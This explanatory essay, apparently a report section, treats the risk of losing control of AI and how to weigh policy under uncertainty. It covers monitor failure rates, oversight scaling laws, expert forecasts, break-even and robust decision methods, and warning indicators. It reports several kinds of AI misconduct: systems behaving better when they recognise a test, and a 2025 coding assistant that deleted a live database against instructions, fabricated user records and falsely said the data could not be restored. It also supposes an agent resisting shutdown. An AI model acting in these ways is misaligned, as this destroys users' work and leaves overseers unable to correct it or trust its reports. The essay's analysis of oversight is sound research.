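Developers can stage incidents and count how often a barrier fails, but the resulting rate, or the 3/n bound if it never fails, applies only to incidents of the same kind. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of familiar incidents and 60% of unfamiliar ones. If a fifth of real incidents are unfamiliar, it will miss 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16% of them. The tests measure the 5%, but the developer has to guess the miss rate for unfamiliar incidents and how common those incidents are.

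The systems under supervision also become more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had language models play four games, each with one side as the overseer, and measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A player rated 400 points below her opponent has an expected score of only 9%. From the results, they calculated the probability of successful oversight across a gap of 400 points, using intermediate models as overseers where that helped:

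| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (a party game with hidden roles) | 13.5% |
| Inspecting computer code | 10.0% |
| Role-play about containing an AI | 9.4% |

Success became even rarer for stronger systems. The games are much simpler than real supervision, and the general ratings came from a public leaderboard that measures ability only roughly, so none of these percentages should go into a risk model as it stands. They do show that a failure rate applies only to a particular task and gap. For the same gap, success was more than five times as likely in the debate as in the role-play.

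A system may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, which makes every barrier look more reliable. A barrier's failure rate may also change because the barrier is working. Suppose a monitor can detect 90 of 100 equally common kinds of misbehaviour, and developers retrain their system until those 90 disappear. The monitor now misses all the misbehaviour that remains, so its failure rate has risen from 10% to 100%, even though the amount of misbehaviour has fallen by 90%. The new rate alone would make the monitor look worthless, while the old rate would greatly overstate how much of the remaining misbehaviour it can catch.

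Finally, people may respond to a safeguard by taking more risk. If monitoring halves the risk per task and the company then gives its agents twice as many dangerous tasks, the total risk is the same as before. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the extra work has benefits, but those benefits don't reduce the risk. Dung and Mai mention that training on human ratings, a standard safety technique, also makes models more useful. This has presumably led people to use them more.

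### Asking experts for both figures

When there is no data on outcomes, analysts can ask experts to estimate the risk with and without a measure. The Delphi study by Noetel and others, published in June 2026, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of the 24 risks that fell within their field, experts estimated how much harm it would do over five years in two scenarios. In one, organisations and governments add no further measures against AI risks. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address them. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or caused more than $100 billion in financial losses.

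Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome. With pragmatic measures, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. None of the 24 fell below 5%. These were the largest reductions:

| Risk | As usual | With measures | Share removed |
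|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% | 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% | 59% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% | 47% |

Misalignment is the category closest to rogue AI, though it doesn't require people to lose control of the AI. The experts apparently believed sensible measures would remove about half the risk.

It is hard to say which measures the experts thought would lower the risk. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the measures short because they feared that a more specific one, such as a share of national income, would anchor people's answers. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. They also didn't ask which measures would work, so the 8-percentage-point drop for misalignment can't be attributed to any particular measure, such as monitoring or regulation.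 Anyone who sees a scenario with mitigations next to one without them will be inclined to give the first a lower number, and the drop was statistically significant for all 24 risks.

The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163, and specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities under business as usual was 17–26%. With that much uncertainty, it means little that misalignment was just below 10% and the centralisation of power just above it.

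A study for the Forecasting Research Institute has a clearer design, although it concerns people who misuse AI and not rogue AI. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about a single event, a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They specified what AI would be able to do and which safeguards would be in place. One safeguard was for AI companies to keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. The other was a law that makes suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives the median expert's estimates:

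| Scenario | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, which is about two thirds of the total in that scenario and nearly nine tenths of the increase over the 0.3%. Readers who disagree can point to which of the three figures they think is wrong, which they can't do with the Delphi study. But the medians may come from different experts, so it would be even better to calculate the effect for each expert and then take the median of those effects.

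The two safeguards also depend on different things. Order screening can work even if somebody has tricked the AI, because another company does the screening and the order is for a physical product. A rogue AI might not need any such product, so an equally independent safeguard could be harder to find.

The baseline in this study went out of date almost immediately. The experts had said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, which most participants didn't expect until after 2030. The researchers then found that an OpenAI model from early 2025 already matched such a team. By the experts' figures, the risk without further safeguards was now five times their baseline estimate.

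The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters predicted the result more accurately than biosecurity and virology experts did, and after seeing it, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for a large outbreak in 2028. They also said they would associate a fivefold improvement from AI in a future trial with only a doubling of the risk. A large change in one step doesn't produce an equally large change in the outcome, including when a countermeasure causes it.

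### Six steps to an estimate

Suppose a government is considering a rule that an outside organisation must monitor AI companies' agents and be able to stop them. An analyst could estimate its effect as follows, with invented figures:

1. *Baseline.* She fixes the event, the horizon and what companies will do without the rule, which includes some monitoring of their own. She puts the probability of a permanent loss of control within ten years at 4%.
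2. *Mechanism.* She asks which routes to that event the rule could interrupt. Outside monitoring helps only if an agent does something on a company's computers that a monitor can see. She thinks such routes make up 60% of the risk.
3. *Failure rate.* The outside monitor misses 20% of staged incidents. She raises this to 40% for real ones, because they will be less familiar and the agents more capable.
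4. *Dependence.* The monitor matters only in cases that the company's own monitoring has already missed. These are harder than average, and the two monitors use similar models, so she expects it to miss 60% of them.
5. *Side effects.* Companies will trust their agents with more dangerous work once somebody else is watching. She thinks this raises the remaining risk by a tenth.
6. *Range.* She repeats the calculation with favourable and unfavourable values for each uncertain input.

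The first five steps give a risk of

4% × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) × 1.1 = 3.3%,

so the rule removes about 0.7 percentage points, or a sixth of the risk. Somebody who had simply applied the test result to the whole baseline would have claimed 80% of it, or 3.2 points.

In the favourable case, she assumes that the rule can interrupt 80% of the risk, that the monitor misses 40% of what reaches it, and that there are no side effects. The risk then falls to 2.1%. In the unfavourable case, she assumes that the rule can interrupt only 40% of the risk, that the monitor misses 80% of what reaches it, and that side effects increase the remaining risk by a fifth. The risk then rises to 4.4%. The rule could therefore remove almost half of the risk or slightly increase it. Her baseline is also uncertain. If it could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, the rule reduces the risk by between 0.5 and 4.8 percentage points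 in the favourable case.

When she changes the three inputs one at a time, the result depends most on what share of the incidents missed by the company's own monitor the outside monitor also misses. That share is also the easiest input to investigate. She can run both monitors on the same 1,000 staged incidents and, if the company's monitor misses 100, count how many of those 100 the outside monitor also misses.

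## Deciding when no single probability can be trusted

A government has to adopt or reject a rule even when the rule could turn out to be very useful or slightly harmful. Some critics think governments should leave the probabilities out of the decision. There are also methods for choosing a policy when the estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

### The case against using the estimates

The most detailed objection comes from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They republished the essay in 2026 because they thought the estimates had not become any more rigorous. They have nothing against forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. They object to governments using probabilities of human extinction from AI to make policy:

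1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. If it relies on a forecast, the forecaster has to supply those reasons.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases, with a reliable theory, or with a record of accurate forecasts.
3. There are no past cases similar enough. Insurers' estimates of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on the data they use. For AI, people have tried extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, which reveal nothing about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
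4. There is no reliable theory. Asteroids are an exception among existential risks, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance.
5. Nobody can test the forecasters. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and nobody will be around to score a forecast of extinction.
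6. Governments should therefore not base policy on these forecasts.

The third and fourth premises are well supported. The three reference classes considered earlier gave very different rates, and the models depended on guessed inputs.

Narayanan and Kapoor support the fifth premise with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does too, except that she never reports less than 1%. They forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first forecaster is better. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare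 events.

That conclusion is too strong. The two forecasters differ only on events with a probability below 1%, so 99% of the questions are useless for comparing them. If both answered the same questions, all about events that rare, roughly a thousand would be enough to tell them apart under the logarithmic rule, which is a lot but feasible for a forecasting contest. The contest still wouldn't show that somebody who is right about rare floods and bankruptcies is also right about AI, so a weaker form of the premise still holds.

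The essay also gives reasons why the estimates may be too high. For example, people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and the logarithmic scoring rule infinitely penalizes a forecast of 0% if the event happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages an unsure forecaster to report the upper end of her range. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, her best answer is the mean of her distribution, which is also the right figure for comparing expected losses. They leave out reasons why the estimates may be too low, because they put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions.

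### What the replies establish

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still acts as if it had an estimate. If it rejects a measure that it expects to be worthwhile at any risk above 3%, it is treating the risk as 3% or lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice has this problem. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They also oppose restricting AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader asked how they could be confident of that when the risk is so hard to estimate, and whether policies should also have to work if the risk is high. Judging whether a policy raises or lowers a risk may be easier than estimating the risk, but it also requires evidence. The reader's second point seems right, because a range of estimates includes high ones.

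Stating probabilities as numbers also reveals disagreements that words can hide, as when two officials both call a risk "serious" but one means 1% and the other 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite lesson from Lina Khan, who considered herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%. They argue that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. This fairly describes what happens to a lone p(doom), but it applies less well to Carlsmith's reviewers, who gave a separate probability for each premise. Their figures showed that they disagreed mainly about making AI safe and recovering from failures.

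In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Harford (2026) adds that even an accurate forecast may be useless. He recounts how planners at a large mainframe manufacturer carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power without seriously considering whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government with a perfect estimate of the probability of losing control still wouldn't know whether to prepare for an AI agent copying itself to rented servers or for people gradually handing over their decisions to AI. Harford also suspects that many predictions serve as small talk or a bid for attention. His criticism applies less to an estimate that comes with scenarios.

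The objection is strongest when somebody uses a single probability to justify an expensive and coercive policy, such as a long halt to AI development. Different experts' estimates would then lead to opposite decisions, and the government would have no good way to choose between the experts. The replies are strongest when a measure is so cheap, or so expensive, that all serious estimates lead to the same decision.

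### The break-even probability

An analyst can find out which kind of decision she has by calculating the break-even probability, the level of risk at which a measure's benefit equals its cost. Let p be the risk without the measure, r the share of that risk it removes, and c its cost as a share of what is at stake. The measure pays if p × r is greater than c, so

break-even probability = c / r.

Take two measures that each remove a third of the risk:

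| | Expensive measure | Cheap measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, as a share of what is at stake | 1% | 0.01% |
| Break-even probability | 3% | 0.03% |
| Expected benefit at a risk of 20% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Expected benefit at a risk of 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The concerned and sceptical groups from the adversarial collaboration, who estimated the risk at 20% and 0.12%, would disagree about the expensive measure but should agree on the cheap one without further debate about the risk, because even the sceptics' estimate is four times its break-even probability.

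"Cheap" can still mean a lot of money. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, 0.01% of the loss is 800,000 lives, or $800 billion at $1 million per life.

The calculation depends on values as well as probabilities, because it measures the cost and the catastrophe in the same unit. People who agree on the probability can therefore disagree about the policy. Somebody who cares about future generations might consider extinction 30 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive today. For them, the expensive measure would cost only a thirtieth of 1% of what is at stake, and its break-even probability would fall from 3% to 0.1%. They should then support the measure even at the sceptics' probability of 0.12%.

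If somebody considers extinction infinitely bad, the break-even probability is zero and every measure is worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. Such a calculation can't guide policy, because nearly any measure could also raise the risk in some unlikely way. For instance, a halt in one country might let a less careful country take the lead, and that possibility would count as infinitely bad too.

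Adding up a policy's harms and benefits also leaves out who is harmed. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a ban on releasing AI models openly, where much of the harm would fall on the people and companies that benefit from open models.

A measure's effect is often as uncertain as the risk. If each measure removed only a sixth of the risk, as the outside monitor did in the central estimate, the break-even probabilities would double to 6% and 0.06%. At the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, the cheap measure is worth its cost if it removes at least a twelfth of the risk. A measure that increases the risk is not justified at any probability. Break-even analysis therefore shifts part of the argument from how large the risk is to how well the measure works, which people can at least partly test.

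### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method for comparing several policies when people disagree about the model as well as the probabilities. It grew out of debates at RAND over military simulations that nobody could validate. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its purpose as making better decisions rather than better predictions. The usual approach is to agree on the assumptions and then calculate the best policy. Here the analyst starts with the policies:

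1. *List the policies.* She also asks the people involved what they want to achieve and what they are unsure about.
2. *Run each policy through many plausible models.* A computer calculates how each policy performs in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. *Find where each policy fails.* The analyst looks for the conditions that best separate the futures in which a policy meets its goals from those in which it doesn't.
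4. *Revise.* She changes the policies to repair their weaknesses and tests them again.

In an early application, researchers compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, both together and neither. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs. They selected 1,611 futures that reproduced the economic record since 1950 but differed by up to a factor of ten in emissions by the middle of the 21st century. Taxes alone worked best if clean technology spread easily or climate change did little damage, though the combination was usually only slightly worse in those cases. Otherwise the combination was better. The researchers then had a computer search for futures that contradicted these findings, and it found none.

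For rogue AI, an analyst could use Carlsmith's chain, Pilditch's network and EleutherAI's equations, each with a wide range of inputs. Johnston did something like the third step when he looked for the conditions that would keep the uncooperative share below 10%. The climate researchers could discard any future that didn't fit fifty years of data, but nobody has such data for rogue AI, so the choice of futures would depend much more on the analyst's judgement. A policy that works in 90% of her futures doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of working, because she might have included too many futures of one kind.

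### One table and three different choices

A small example shows how this method differs from two older ways of choosing. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and that controlling AI may turn out to be easy, moderately difficult or hard. Without new measures, the risk is 0% in the easy world, 10% in the moderate one and 60% in the hard one. Outside monitoring costs 1 unit and lowers the last two figures to 5% and 50%. A long halt to AI development costs 20 units, including the lost benefits of AI, and lowers them to 1% and 10%. The table shows each policy's cost plus the expected damage:

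| Policy | Easy | Moderate | Hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 0 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Outside monitoring | 1 | 6 | 51 | 21 |
| Long halt | 20 | 21 | 30 | 20 |

*Expected value* requires a probability for each world. A sceptic who gives the three worlds 90%, 9% and 1% expects to lose 1.5 units with no new measures, 2.0 with monitoring and 20.2 with a halt, so she would do nothing. Someone more worried, who gives them 30%, 40% and 30%, expects to lose 22, 18 and 23.4 units under the same three options, so he would choose monitoring.

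*Minimax regret* requires no probabilities. A policy's regret in a given world is how much worse it does than the best policy for that world. In the hard world, monitoring loses 51 units and a halt loses 30, so the regret of monitoring is 21. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the halt, whose largest regret is 20, compared with 21 for monitoring.

Regret accounts for mistakes in either direction. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the possible errors in deciding whether to sign a proposed treaty to stop progress towards superintelligence. If governments wrongly refuse to sign, humanity goes extinct. If they wrongly sign, they give up economic, scientific, medical and military benefits, and may fall behind countries that break the treaty or stay out of it.

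However, minimax regret gives the hard world the same influence whether its probability is 50% or one in a million. The choice can also depend on an option that nobody would take. Suppose a subsidy for faster AI development would gain 5 units in the easy world but lose 15 in the moderate one and 80 in the hard one. Its largest regret is 50, so the rule rejects it. But adding it to the options raises the best result in the easy world to a gain of 5, which increases the largest regret of a halt from 20 to 25 and leaves that of monitoring at 21. The rule now favours monitoring, although the outcomes of the three original policies have not changed.

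An analyst who uses *robust decision making* would treat the table as a first draft. Suppose she wants a policy with a regret of no more than 10 in any world. All three fail, monitoring only in the hard world and a halt in the other two. She therefore tries monitoring with a trigger, under which the government prepares for a halt but orders one only if it sees a certain warning sign. Preparing costs another unit. She assumes that the sign appears in time in 80% of hard worlds, 20% of moderate ones and 5% of easy ones, and that the halt then works as well as an immediate one. In the hard world, the loss is

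2 + 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 36.

The new policy's loss is 3 in the easy world and 10.2 in the moderate world. Its regrets across the three worlds are 3, 4.2 and 6, so it meets her standard. The concerned person would also prefer it, because it lowers her expected loss from 18 units to 15.8. The sceptic would still rather do nothing, but the new policy would raise her expected loss by only about 2.5 units.

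The analyst can also show which beliefs would favour each policy. If the moderate world has a probability of 25%, the trigger does better than plain monitoring when the hard world has a probability above 15%. A minister then only has to judge whether the hard world's probability is above or below 15%. The result depends on how well the trigger works. If the sign appeared in time in only 30% of hard worlds, the trigger's regret in the hard world would rise from 6 to 16.

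### Choosing the triggers

An adaptive plan sets out what to do now, what to watch for, and how to respond if it appears. In the climate study, the carbon tax rose every year but returned to its starting level if the economy went into recession. The subsidy ended when the new technology either reached a certain market share or failed to take off after a certain number of years. Officials could check these conditions using ordinary statistics.

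Finding equally clear conditions for AI is difficult. In a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to watch for an attack. An indicator is a behaviour that would suggest a coming loss of control, and an indication is documented evidence that it has occurred. They propose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals that training failed to reveal, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. The indications determine a warning level:

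| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have broken down, corrections fail and there is large-scale harm |

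One of the report's cases shows how hard the levels are to apply. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database against explicit instructions, created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three indicators in this case, as well as concealment and obvious harm, which together make up three of the four signs of level 4. They also describe the incident as isolated and quickly contained, which sounds more like level 2. The definitions don't make clear whether level 4 requires all four signs, so two officials could reasonably assign different levels.

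Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level and leave concrete responses to later publications, so for now an adaptive plan can use their scale only to decide what to watch for. They also warn that control may fail in unforeseen ways, that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by level 4, and that AI can act faster than people can respond. A government that waits for level 4 before responding may therefore be too late.

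They argue that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make the risk a national priority, but they don't derive this figure. At 5%, a measure that removes a third of the risk is worth up to 1.7% of what is at stake. Cheaper measures are worthwhile at much lower probabilities, so each measure should have its own threshold.

The break-even probability can also show how strong a warning sign has to be to justify a measure. For the expensive measure, the break-even probability was 3%. Somebody who starts at 2% would reach it after evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, while the sceptics, who start at 0.12%, would need a ratio of about 26. An agent that kept running for a week despite serious attempts to shut it down might be evidence that strong. The sceptics could then oppose the expensive measure today but agree now to adopt it if that happened. The concerned group would probably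 want an earlier trigger, but this agreement might still be better for them than none.

Earlier triggers produce more false alarms, as they did in Johnston's simulation. Developers could also make a trigger useless by training away the visible sign without fixing the cause. A trigger also does nothing if people dismiss the warning, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face break-in.

### What the European code asks for

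The European Union already asks some AI companies to estimate these risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models and requires companies to assess risks including loss of control. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

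For each major risk, a company that signs commits to the following:

- *Scenarios and models.* It describes how the harm could happen and models the risk with methods that are at least state of the art.
- *Estimates.* It estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It can use numbers, such as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, but a label such as "moderate" is also acceptable.
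- *Limits.* It sets measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and explains which risks it considers acceptable and why.
- *A safety margin.* It allows for tests that underestimate the model, later improvements in the model's abilities, and safeguards that fail or that somebody gets around.
- *A decision.* It goes ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, and if necessary restricts or withdraws the model.
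- *Forecasts.* It estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, as a range of dates or a probability distribution if it likes.

CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories has discussed combining these forecasts into an industry-wide view. A combined forecast would hide individual companies' plans, but it would also hide the companies' disagreements unless the taskforce published the range of forecasts.

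The code avoids false precision by accepting labels instead of numbers, but a regulator can't put "moderate" into a break-even calculation. The safety margin is a more practical answer to unreliable estimates. If a company believes that a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 80% of a set of hacking tasks, and that its tests may understate the model's ability by 15 percentage points, it should act when the model scores 65% on those tests.

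The code leaves companies to propose and justify their own limits on risk, but some researchers would prefer a numerical threshold. Suppose a regulator allowed a yearly risk of existential catastrophe from AI of no more than 1 in 10,000. If the risk were the same every year until 2100, the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12% would be about 1 in 65,000 a year, well within the limit. The concerned group's 20% would be about 1 in 350 a year, almost 30 times the limit. Experience couldn't settle which group is right, because by the 3/n rule it would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe to confirm that the limit had been met. A regulator could still use the limit as a goal when deciding which abilities require which safeguards, and then check the abilities and safeguards, which it can measure.
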